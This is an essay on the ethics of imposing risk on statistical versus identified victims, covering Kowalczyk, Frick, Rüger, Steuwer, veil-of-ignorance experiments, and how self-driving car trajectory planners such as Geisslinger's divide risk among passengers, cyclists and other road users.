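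A, B and C each have a 1/3 chance of dying if you push and a 2/3 chance if you don't. As far as anyone can tell, pushing is in each person's interest. Yet you would be dropping a person in front of a trolley to stop it, just as in the ordinary footbridge case. The only difference is that the victim is statistical (an unknown member of a group in which someone will be harmed) rather than identified (known in advance).

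Kowalczyk compares this case with Transparent Footbridge, in which everyone knows who is in which suitcase, and distinguishes three positions. Permissivism rejects constraints, so you should push in both cases. Ex-post deontology applies the constraint regardless of what anyone knows, so you should push in neither. Ex-ante deontology lifts the constraint when an act gives everyone better prospects than the alternatives, so you should push only when nobody knows who is in which suitcase.

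The middle position has an attractive rationale. Robert Nozick, a prominent defender of constraints, said they reflect our separate existences, because the person harmed gets no good that outweighs the sacrifice. In Opaque Footbridge, however, each person gets a better chance of survival.

In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) argues that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody. He reasons that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that dealing with a group can consist of many such dealings with individuals. Once you can see who is who, and so know about the particular lives at stake, Hare thinks your reasons for and against pushing become incommensurable, meaning that neither set is stronger and they are not equally strong, so you may push or not.

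Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, agrees that not knowing who will die affects the ethics of killing, but he places the incommensurability in the opaque case, where you don't know who is on the footbridge. A person's interest in surviving is hard to balance against the value of their autonomy, so it is permissible either to push or not to push. Pushing is impermissible when you know who is on the footbridge.

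| View | Suitcases closed | Everyone knows who is where |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |
| Hare | Push | Either |
| Setiya | Either | Don't push |

Both explanations are open to doubt. Setiya points out that the transparent case would be no different if the three people were perfect duplicates, or strangers you knew nothing about. Kowalczyk similarly objects to Setiya that the opaque case would be no different if the suitcases held children too young to have any autonomy.

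Hare also has to explain why you shouldn't simply defer to what you would prefer if you knew more. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this alternative in its discussion of Hare's earlier book, *The Limits of Kindness*. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one particular person in 3 hours and a different person in 2.5. On this view, you may still have no preference when you don't know which is which. Hare replies that your better-informed preferences aren't always the right guide when you have to decide in ignorance.

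### A change of mind at one o'clock

Kowalczyk's main argument against the middle position adds a second decision. It is noon, and the trolley will pass under the footbridge at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so you can topple the suitcase only if you start pushing at once and keep pushing until the trolley arrives. Otherwise, you can walk away at noon. By 13:00, everyone will have peeked out of their suitcases. If you stop pushing then, the person on the footbridge will see you and be mildly traumatised by the narrow escape.

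At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so ex-ante deontology requires it. At one o'clock, the person on the footbridge turns out to be, say, A, who would be better off if you stopped, so the constraint applies again and you must stop. The two people on the track die, as they would have if you had walked away, and A has been traumatised for nothing. Kowalczyk calls this a violation of Sequential Pareto, which forbids any plan that is certain to turn out the same as another available plan except that someone is worse off. The same can happen on Hare's view, which requires you to push at noon and permits you to stop at one, and on Setiya's, which permits you to push at noon and requires you to stop at one.

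The natural reply is to plan ahead. A "sophisticated" agent foresees that she will stop at one o'clock, so she never starts. Kowalczyk answers with a case in which the agent can push a well-oiled lever at noon or at one. Pushing at noon makes the two survivors listen to an extra hour of screaming. The sophisticated agent knows that she would refuse to push once she knew who was on the footbridge, so she pushes at noon, before she finds out. Everyone's prospects are better than if she waited and then refused. But the two survivors are certain to be worse off than if she had waited and then pushed, and she has avoided learning something relevant at their expense. People sometimes have good reason to limit their own later choices, usually because they expect to be weak or confused, but this agent does it because her own moral principles would later lead her to refuse.

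A "resolute" agent sticks to a plan that was in everyone's interest when it began. She waits until one o'clock and pushes, and nobody suffers needlessly. Thomson once defended an exception of this kind. Kowalczyk objects that such an exception makes too much depend on the distant past. Suppose you foresaw in 1990 that you would face a transparent footbridge case in 2020. On the resolute view, it matters whether you also foresaw who would be on the footbridge, which is hard to believe. It is also unclear how far back we should look. If at some earlier time nobody could have guessed who would be on the bridge, pushing the man in the ordinary case might be permissible after all.

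Ex-post deontology escapes these problems by forbidding the first step, so Kowalczyk needs another argument against it. He replaces the lever in Opaque Footbridge with three buttons, each of which moves one person into a second arrangement where the suitcase on the footbridge will fall. Pressing A's button cuts A's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and changes nothing for B and C. If you ought to help a person when nobody else is affected, you should prefer pressing one button to none, two to one, and three to two. But pressing all three amounts to pushing the lever, which ex-post deontology ranks below pressing none, so the preferences form a cycle.

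Kowalczyk then describes a timer that offers these options in a particular order and shows that an ex-post deontologist who plans ahead will stop the timer at the start, traumatising the survivor for nothing. The deontologist can avoid this only by refusing to press a button that helps one person and affects nobody else. Kowalczyk thinks refusing would show more concern for the causal structure of the situation than for the person.

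Kowalczyk concludes that we should give up constraints altogether. That is a lot to give up to avoid some needless trauma in an elaborate series of choices, and many deontologists will prefer to reject the principle about single persons. He also constructs a similar circle in a case where everyone knows who is where throughout. If that argument works, constraints conflict with acting in everyone's interest even when everyone is fully informed, so ignorance about the victims only makes the conflict easier to see.

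### Justifying a risk to each person

Contractualism gives a different reason to look at each person's prospects. T. M. Scanlon, its best-known defender, holds that an act is right only if it can be justified to every person by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf. To choose between two options, a contractualist finds the strongest individual complaint against each and takes the option whose strongest complaint is weaker.

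This rules out aggregation, which means adding up different people's claims so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. In Scanlon's example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers for fifteen minutes. No viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his, so we must free him however many people are watching.

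*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) uses an example from Johann Frick to explain how versions of contractualism differ under risk. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with one paralysed leg. The other would give each child, independently, a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death.

Ex post contractualists consider the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. They choose the first vaccine because some child is practically certain to die under the second, and a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is, so they choose the second.

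Frick defends the ex ante view by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine is worth 8 to her, and the second has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so a guardian who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same holds for every other child. We could therefore justify the second vaccine to each of them, including those who die, because it was in their interest when we had to choose. This is a very good argument, and Rüger admits to finding it seductive.

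Frick's view also treats identified victims differently. Suppose a third vaccine would protect 999,000 children completely but fail in 1,000 whom doctors have already identified from their genes. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second vaccine, but the 1,000 have complaints that nobody can discount, so Frick rejects the third.

Rüger's main charge is that ex ante contractualism brings aggregation back in. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must tell him whether to shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 others, whose occupants will survive with permanent disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist will save her. Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be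 in any of them. The expected well-being of each hostage is

- if he shoots at the 25: (1/26) × 10 + (25/26) × 9.5 ≈ 9.52
- if he shoots at the one: (25/26) × 10 + (1/26) × 0 ≈ 9.62

The ex ante view therefore implies that you should let one person die to spare 25 people a fairly minor harm. If fewer than 20 people were in heavy boxes, the same calculation would favour saving the one. A utilitarian who added up everyone's well-being would switch to saving the one at the same threshold.

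Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". The size of the group matters because it changes each person's odds, and nobody has added one person's disfigurement to another's. This describes the reasoning fairly, but it won't reassure anyone who opposed aggregation because of what it does to people like Zeta. She still dies for the same small benefits to others, and the only difference is that nobody knows beforehand who she will be.

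The ex ante view can also give too little weight to statistical victims. In another of Frick's examples, a mining company can rescue Jones, a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or spend the money on reducing the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners. The safety measures would save two lives on average, but no miner's complaint about a 2 percent risk is as strong as Jones's, so the ex ante view favors rescuing him. It would still favor rescuing him if there were 1,000 other miners and the safety measures would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that this goes too far and would count a much greater loss of life as a separate consideration. Rüger reasonably objects that ex post contractualists could also appeal to separate considerations whenever their own theory gave bad results.

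### Doomed and luckless victims

In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) argues that it matters whether the victim's fate is already settled, not whether we can identify the victim. He uses cases from Michael Otsuka in which a government must avert a catastrophe by releasing a hazard over either Florida, where a man named Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or California, where one of forty million people will die. In the first version, the Californian who would die has a rare genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that person is. In the second, a giant roulette wheel selects the victim by a truly random process.

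In both versions, each Californian we can name faces a risk of one in forty million. Steuwer argues that in the first version the release would certainly kill a particular person, the Californian with the genetic predisposition, who therefore has a full complaint against it that outweighs Bob Johnson's. In the second version, the roulette, nobody is already certain to be killed, so the government may release the hazard over California. We can truthfully tell the person it kills that they could have survived. In the case of Rüger's opaque boxes, this view protects the hostage behind ordinary glass, who is already there when you choose.

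Steuwer supports the distinction with a wartime story that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific, pilots had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Sending half of them on one-way flights with heavier bombs would have spared the other half, doubling the survival rate, but the base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the best explanation for the refusal is an objection to dooming people.

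On this view, if a vaccine will kill one person in a million, its permissibility may depend on whether the deaths come from random mutations or from an undetected gene, even though everyone has the same evidence about their own risk. Steuwer accepts this odd consequence. The view also requires real chance in the world. If everything were already determined, every victim would be doomed, and the view would imply the same conclusion about the roulette wheel as about the gene.

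One problem for ex post contractualism is that its verdict can change with the size of the group. In another of Steuwer's cases, polluted water will make every Californian lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each person, independently, a one in forty million chance of dying. Across the state, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody will die, so the ex post view may forbid the chemical. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance is only about 1 percent, so the view may allow the county to use it. If every county did so, each Californian would face the same risk as under the statewide policy that the view may forbid.

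### Sharing risks fairly

All these tests apply to one risky act at a time, whereas the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looks at the system the act belongs to. He starts from a person's right not to be put at risk by others, then allows an exposure if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Other drivers endanger me, for example, but I may drive too, and I benefit from the goods and ambulances that travel by road.

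This answers the worry that every driver wrongs everyone she passes, without requiring each journey to benefit the people it endangers. It is also stricter than cost-benefit analysis, because gains to others cannot justify exposing someone to risk who gets nothing from the arrangement. However, someone has to decide what counts as equitable and where the system ends. For example, a factory's neighbours may gain nothing from the factory but a great deal from industry as a whole.

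FitzPatrick (2023), in *Shunted trolleys and other diversions*, applies a related idea to the trolley problem. He thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley, despite Thomson's change of mind, and that minor revisions to Foot's theory can explain why. Lillehammer summarises the proposal as relying on reasonable norms of shared risk to innocent life in public spaces. People who work on or near a railway might well accept a rule that allows a bystander to divert a runaway trolley towards the smaller number, since each is more likely to be among the five than to be the one. But if everyone were equally likely to need organs, the same reasoning would recommend a rule allowing surgeons to take them. Norms of shared risk must therefore specify which dangers people share, because the odds don't determine that.

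### The veil of ignorance

John Rawls's veil of ignorance is a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of justice for their society without knowing what position they will occupy in it. Rawls expected them to make the worst-off position as good as possible, a strategy called maximin. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise average welfare, reasoning as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

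In Rüger's opaque boxes, the two predictions differ. Harsanyi's chooser lets the villain shoot at the single box because that gives everyone higher expected well-being. A maximin chooser tells him to shoot at the 25 because the worst result there is 9.5 instead of 0. In Opaque Footbridge, maximin gives no guidance, because the worst result is death whatever you do.

The people in the suitcases really don't know where they are, while those behind Rawls's veil only imagine their ignorance. Critics have long objected that what we would choose in ignorance is irrelevant once we know the facts. Kowalczyk's argument about noon and one o'clock is partly meant to answer them by showing the drawbacks of choosing one way before the identities are known and another way after. The veil may also misrepresent what we owe to different people. In *One by one moral theory*, Steuwer argues that respect for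 separate persons requires us to consider each person's point of view separately, but a single chooser who might turn out to be anyone tends to merge these points of view into one gamble.

The veil of ignorance changes how people judge dilemmas, whatever its authority. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Participants first considered a dilemma without knowing which of the people affected they would be, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the standard version of the same dilemma. One experiment asked whether the law should make a self-driving car swerve. Behind the veil, a participant had a 1 in 10 chance of dying if the law required the car to swerve and a 9 in 10 chance if it required the car to stay on course.

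Unsurprisingly, people prefer the smaller chance of dying. More interestingly, the exercise also made participants' judgments more utilitarian after the veil was gone. The effect appeared in the car dilemma, a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a real choice between a more and a less effective charity. Huang and colleagues attribute it to impartial thinking, and report that neither anchoring nor a general habit of taking other people's perspectives explains it.

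*Moral Decision Making* criticises the exercise because participants were told to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective" and were given even odds of being each person affected. The even odds do limit the exercise's use for policy on cars, because road users don't know their chances of being the passenger or the pedestrian, and those chances are certainly not equal for everyone.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked 2,508 participants across five studies to choose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group with the assistant and three other players, who were in fact computer bots. The four players' positions ranged from a sparse field to a dense one. The assistant could help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players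 who already had dense fields. Only some participants knew their position when they chose.

In the second study, with 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times higher behind the veil, enough to turn an even split into a 72 percent majority. The effect also appeared in three other studies, with odds ratios of 9.3, 2.2 and 4.5, though the estimates from the two smaller samples are very imprecise. It was not significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". Phrases such as "most disadvantaged" may therefore explain part of the effect.

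Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that principle when it would cost them money, compared with 30 percent of those who had chosen it with full knowledge. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest were no more likely to keep their principle if they had chosen it behind the veil (29 percent did, compared with 33 percent of those who had chosen it with full knowledge). In the first study, mentions of fairness predicted participants' choices behind the veil far better than their attitudes to risk did.

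One set of experiments seems to show that people behind the veil favour the greater good, and the other that they favour the worst-off. The results probably differ because the experiments offered different options. In the car dilemma, someone dies whichever way the car goes, so a person behind the veil can improve only their odds of survival. In the harvesting game, only one of the two principles improves the worst position. Neither set of experiments offered a choice like Rüger's, in which the option with the best average outcome leaves one person dead.

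### Software written before its victims are known

Software comes closer to the cases in Kowalczyk's argument than most human decisions do, though a commenter on *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, a forum post that restates the argument, complains that such cases never happen in the real world. A carmaker decides how its cars will respond to danger long before anyone knows who will be in the way, which corresponds to noon. The cars' sensors detect particular people later, which corresponds to one o'clock.

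If nobody can intervene after the release, the program carries out the earlier decision. Someone who holds the middle position could then approve a program that occasionally sacrifices one person to save two, because no one has to choose again when the victim appears. The resolute reply also becomes more plausible, because a software version has a release date and the carmaker can point to everyone's prospects on that date instead of searching the whole past.

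But a release is rarely final, since the carmaker can send out an update and a passenger may be able to take the wheel. Frick also requires each separate action to be justifiable to everyone, in order to rule out schemes such as choosing people at random and then experimenting on them. It's unclear whether a car's swerve is a separate action by the carmaker or part of the release. The county problem can also recur, because an update released town by town might pass the ex post test in every town but fail it for the whole country.

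A bigger difficulty is that the ignorance about who will be harmed is only partial. Nobody knows which cyclist a car will hit, but a carmaker may be able to predict that cyclists as a group will bear more of the danger. For example, a carmaker might have to choose between two versions of its software for cars in a city of 100,000 people, 10,000 of whom cycle.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
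| Yearly risk of death for each cyclist | 2 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Yearly risk of death for everyone else | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The new version saves lives overall. Someone behind the veil with an equal chance of being any resident would choose it, because it cuts her risk from 2 to 1.4 in 100,000. Ex post contractualists would probably choose it too, since a death is less likely and all the victims would have equally strong complaints. Ex ante contractualists would keep the old version, because a cyclist can complain of an extra risk of 3 in 100,000, while nobody else can complain of more than 1. Hansson would ask what cyclists get in return, since they put others in much less danger than drivers do.

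A carmaker cannot escape the cyclists' complaint by declining to find out how its program affects them. Frick allows people to act in ignorance when learning more would be too burdensome to reasonably expect of them, but comparing a program's results for cyclists and for other road users would rarely be that burdensome. Better data could also narrow the group from cyclists to those who ride at night, and then to those who ride at night on one unlit road. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint strengthens gradually as her risk rises. Under ex-ante deontology, the verdict changes much more abruptly, because the constraint is lifted only when an act improves everyone's prospects. It returns if even one person can expect to lose, and software that affects millions of people will almost always have at least one such person.

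## Dividing small risks among road users

A car can shift danger from one person to another without hitting anyone. When it drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the truck brings it closer to the cyclist. Hitting the truck would mostly injure the people in the car, while hitting the cyclist would mostly injure the cyclist, so each small change in lane position shifts some risk from one to the other. Speed, braking and following distance have similar effects. A software update that only changes cars' usual position in the lane might make a city safer for most people but more dangerous for cyclists.

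### From a single crash to an injury rate

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher, proposed treating such decisions as risk management, which means comparing the expected harm of each option. In one of Goodall's examples, a self-driving car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the next lane would give it a better view, but would also carry a tiny chance of a crash because its sensors might have missed a vehicle in the blind spot.

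Goodall also saw that minimising total risk can be unfair. If cars leave more room behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a crash, more of the remaining crashes will involve small, cheap cars, whose owners tend to have less money. This effect would be unintended, and nobody could detect it from a single crash.

Bull bars, the metal frames that some drivers fit to the front of a car, are a precedent for regulating small risks to other road users. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) takes part of its title from them. Studies found that bull bars made crashes more dangerous for pedestrians and cyclists, and the European Union decided to prohibit them (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, 2021). The harm was visible only in injury rates, because it would usually have been impossible to say that a particular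 pedestrian would have survived without the bar.

Lane position could work the same way. Suppose that passing ten centimetres closer raises the chance of killing a cyclist from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. Neither the passenger nor the cyclist would notice the difference. But if cars with this software pass cyclists a billion times a year, ten more cyclists would die each year. Fried raised this problem of scale.

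Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, call this the statistical trolley problem and illustrate it with two programs that would each cut deaths from 100 to 20:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 |
| Balanced program | 15 | 5 |
| Passenger-first program | 1 | 19 |

Both programs have the same expected number of deaths, so someone who counts only deaths would be indifferent between them. Moving from one to the other trades 14 passenger deaths for 14 cyclist deaths, but the two groups may differ greatly in size. If there are 90,000 passengers and 10,000 cyclists, the balanced program adds a risk of about 1.6 in 10,000 for each passenger, while the passenger-first program adds a risk of 14 in 10,000 for each cyclist. An ex ante contractualist would therefore choose the balanced program.

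### How a car can calculate the division

Geisslinger and colleagues also proposed a way for a car to divide these risks deliberately. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed the proposal into working software, and a journal version followed in 2023. The software plans a trajectory, which is the car's path and speed over the next few seconds. It runs in a loop:

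1. It generates many trajectories that the car could follow, and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. Exceeding a set maximum risk, for example, moves a trajectory to a lower level.
3. It takes the highest level that contains any trajectories and calculates a cost for each of them.
4. The car starts to follow the trajectory with the lowest cost, and the loop begins again at the next time step.

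The risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

R = *p* × H.

To estimate *p*, the software uses a neural network to predict where each road user will go, as a bell-shaped spread of positions around the most likely path. It then calculates how likely the car is to be in the same place. The 2021 proposal also allows for noisy sensors and people hidden behind obstacles, but the tested version includes only the uncertainty about where other road users are heading.

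Harm runs from 0, when nobody is hurt, to 1. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's speed. If road user A collides with B, the change in A's speed is

Δ*v* = *m*ᴮ / (*m*ᴬ + *m*ᴮ) × √(*v*ᴬ² + *v*ᴮ² − 2*v*ᴬ*v*ᴮ cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, the superscripts A and B indicate the road user, and α is the angle of the collision. Suppose a car weighing 1,500 kg and travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle and is riding at 18 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by about 30 km/h and the car's by about 2. A curve fitted to American crash records then converts the change in speed into a probability of serious injury:

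H = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*ₐ))

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants estimated from the records, and *c*ₐ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. There is one version for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

The model does not use age or sex, and Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly decline to judge whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But their score still implies a judgment, because it counts all injuries above a certain severity equally. A collision that is certain to break someone's thigh gets the same score as one that is certain to kill.

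The probability of hitting a particular person changes along the trajectory, so the software uses the highest value of *p* × H as that person's risk. This avoids counting the same collision several times, but it also gives driving beside a cyclist for ten seconds the same risk as passing in two seconds if the highest value is the same.

### The cost of a trajectory

The cost function is where the moral principles come in. With *n* road users, it combines four quantities:

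- the average risk, J_B = Σ R_i / *n*;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of people, J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / (number of pairs);
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, J_M = (max H_i)^γ, where γ is at least 1;
- a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i is at least 0 and below 1.

The risk cost is then

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

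and the weights w determine how much each principle counts. The 2021 version had only the first three terms, and added up the risks and differences without averaging them.

Geisslinger and colleagues combined the principles because each one fails alone. Minimising the total risk allows a very high risk to one person if others gain enough. Minimising inequality would favour a trajectory certain to kill two people over one that leaves one of them unharmed and gives the other a 1 percent chance of a scratch. The third principle, which they call maximin, ranks trajectories by their worst possible harm, regardless of its probability. Suppose one trajectory gives a single person a 1 percent chance of a harm of 1 and leaves everyone else unhurt, while another is certain to inflict a harm of 0.99 on everybody. Maximin selects the second, however many people it injures.

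That last failure would disappear if the third term used each person's risk instead of the harm, since 0.01 is much less than 0.99. Geisslinger and colleagues keep harm separate because they want the software to distinguish a near-certain bruise from a remote chance of death, which can have the same risk. That aim is reasonable, but their term gives a one-in-a-billion collision the same weight as a probable one.

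The responsibility discount can apply to people who break traffic rules, to drivers of heavy vehicles because of the danger they bring to the road, and to whoever had the best chance of avoiding the collision, such as the driver behind in a rear-end crash. Geisslinger and colleagues keep the discount, r_i, below 1 so that the car always gives some weight to everyone's safety. But the published formula averages the risks over the number of road users, *n*, and does not average the discounts. With four road users, raising the risk to anyone whose r_i is above 0.25 would lower the cost, so the total-risk part of the formula would reward endangering them. Dividing the discount by *n* as well would fix this, and is presumably what they meant.

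In ordinary driving, the software weighs risk against lost time and discomfort, so it may trade some of a cyclist's safety for the passenger's convenience. It considers risk alone only when no trajectory is fully valid, for instance because all of them exceed the maximum risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that maximum, the car stays behind. The maximum resembles the deontologist's limit on the probability of killing and has the same weakness, because it applies to each trajectory separately and doesn't limit the combined risk of the thousands a car follows every day.

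The method also applies to the original trolley case if every probability is set to 1. Killing one person then gives a total risk of 1, and killing five gives a total of 5. The inequality and maximin terms are the same for both tracks, so the car kills the one person as long as total risk has any weight. Geisslinger and colleagues say this agrees with human intuition, which is true for the tram driver case. But they had to leave out the difference between acting and letting something happen, because a car has no preset track, and the cost function does not distinguish harming someone as a means from harming them as a side effect. The method would therefore not reproduce the usual verdict on the footbridge case.

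Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, alongside a "selfish" planner that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical planner put other people at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because a crash injures them more.

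The simulated crashes support this less clearly. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. They didn't test the responsibility discount, because the simulated road users could not react to the car. They also didn't compare the ethical planner with one that simply minimised total risk, so the whole improvement may come from counting other people's risk at all, with the equality and maximin terms adding nothing. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced plans to test the software on real roads with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

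### Three ways past a cyclist

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A car is about to pass a cyclist as another car approaches from the opposite direction, and a truck close behind rules out slowing down. Manoeuvre A stays in the lane and passes close to the cyclist. Manoeuvre C moves partly over the centre line. Manoeuvre B moves further over and cuts back in sharply. The risks are in expected serious injuries per ten million such manoeuvres.

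| | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Total | Sum of differences | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 14 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 14 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 | 10 | 9 |

A has the lowest total risk, B divides the risk most equally, and C has the lowest maximum risk to any one person. Yet B is worse than C for all three people. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, because it seems perverse to prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone just because it is more equal.

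Combining the principles doesn't necessarily prevent this. If we average the risks and differences, use the highest risk as the third term and give all three terms a weight of 1, the totals are 28 for A, 20 for B and 19.3 for C. C has the lowest total by a small margin, but B has the lowest if the weight on equality rises above 1.2. With the unaveraged sums of the 2021 version, B and C tie at 40, so the effect of equal weights depends on whether the formula uses sums or averages. The simplest remedy is to discard any manoeuvre that is worse for everyone than another before calculating the totals.

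People with different moral views will disagree about whether the car should choose A or C. Someone who wants the worst-off person to be as safe as possible will choose C, because that person's risk is 9 under C and 14 under A. A contractualist who compares what each person stands to lose will choose A, because the passenger would lose 6 under C and the cyclist would lose only 5 under A. This gives the passenger the stronger complaint, even though the passenger is safer than the cyclist either way. To avoid this result, a contractualist must give extra weight to the complaints of people who already face more danger, or of people who didn't create it.

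The better choice also depends on whether people switch roles. Someone who is equally likely to be the passenger, the cyclist or the oncoming driver should prefer A, because their average risk is 6 under A and 7 under C, but someone who always cycles should prefer C, because their risk is 14 under A and 9 under C.

The ranking also depends on the harm estimates. Suppose the model estimates cyclists' injuries at half their true level. The cyclists' true risks are then 28 under A, 20 under B and 18 under C, and the totals become 32, 40 and 30. C now has both the lowest total and the lowest maximum. The order of A and C reverses once the cyclists' true risks are more than 60 percent above the estimates. Errors of that size are plausible in a model that cannot detect a seat belt or tell a frail cyclist from a strong one.

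The car also has more information about its own risks than about other people's. It can estimate its chance of colliding with each road user around it, but it estimates each other road user's risk only from a possible collision with the car. This makes its own risk look too high compared with theirs. A planner designed to equalise risks could therefore shift some of the danger onto others. Geisslinger and colleagues noticed this imbalance and suggested dividing the car's own risk by the number of possible collisions, but left a full solution for later work.

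### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify the weights, but their 2021 paper describes two proposals from other writers. Gogoll and Müller argue that everyone would be better off under a single mandatory setting. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor suggest an "ethical knob" that lets passengers choose a point between altruism and egoism, with higher insurance premiums for those who choose more egoistic settings.

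The obvious problem with the knob is that the cyclist doesn't get one. We usually let people choose risks for themselves, but a passenger who turns the knob towards egoism chooses risks for somebody else. The higher premium would help compensate people after a crash, but it wouldn't give them a say beforehand. By 2022, Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the weights to come from a consensus of all road users, although they still allowed that countries or even individuals might want different settings. They proposed user studies as the next step, and there are now surveys of how people want risk divided. A survey could show which weights people would accept, but cyclists and pedestrians are outnumbered in many places, and majority support for A would not answer the cyclist's complaint.

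One clear advantage of explicit weights is that investigators could check after a crash which term determined the car's choice, and the public could object to a weight before anyone was hurt. A car that learned its behaviour entirely from human driving would also divide risk among road users, but nobody would have stated how.

### Moving risk to people outside the car

Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour passengers, who pay for the car or the ride. Berkey argues in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that they should not act on this reason. The argument concerns the period when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers.

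In Berkey's Cliffside Road case, a bus with a driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the path of a self-driving car with one occupant. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with about a 90 percent chance of going over the cliff. If the car steers into the rock wall instead, its occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying, and the bus will almost certainly be safe. Programming the car to always protect its occupant would therefore lead to about 28 expected deaths in this case, compared with about 0.1 if it steered into the wall.

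In Country Road, a subtler case, a small car with two people inside has stopped across the lane, and a self-driving SUV cannot brake in time. Hitting the small car would almost certainly kill its passenger. Steering into a concrete wall would give the SUV's occupant a 2 percent chance of dying and a 30 percent chance of serious injury. The safest choice for the occupant is to cross the other lane to the far shoulder, but an approaching truck would then have a 70 percent chance of swerving into the stopped car and, if it did, a 90 percent chance of killing both people in it. The expected number of deaths is 1.26, higher than for either of the other choices. Yet the SUV would probably not be in a crash, so its manufacturer's safety record would look perfect.

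Berkey's principle is that carmakers should divide the risks of the road equally among everyone who might be harmed, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to. Reducing total harm is one such reason and takes priority, so the principle would never favour B over C. Berkey expects equal division and harm reduction to conflict rarely, because people cannot predict which position they will occupy in a dangerous situation.

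That is plausible for people in different cars, but much less so for cyclists, who know which position they will occupy. If minimising total harm always came first, Berkey's principle would select manoeuvre A, which gives the cyclist seven times the passenger's risk. But Berkey also thinks that people who choose to ride in vehicles should bear more of the danger than pedestrians and cyclists, who create little or none. It may even be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian to save several occupants. This counts in favour of C, but it also means that reducing total harm can't always take priority. Berkey doesn't work out how much extra harm the special position of pedestrians and cyclists would justify.

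Differences in wealth make the problem worse because self-driving cars will probably be expensive at first, so favouring their occupants would tend to shift risk from richer people to poorer ones. If everyone could afford the safer technology, Berkey would accept some priority for those who chose it. Ride-hailing weakens the argument about wealth, since passengers pay for a trip rather than a car, though Berkey expects that for some time rides will cost more than driving an ordinary car.

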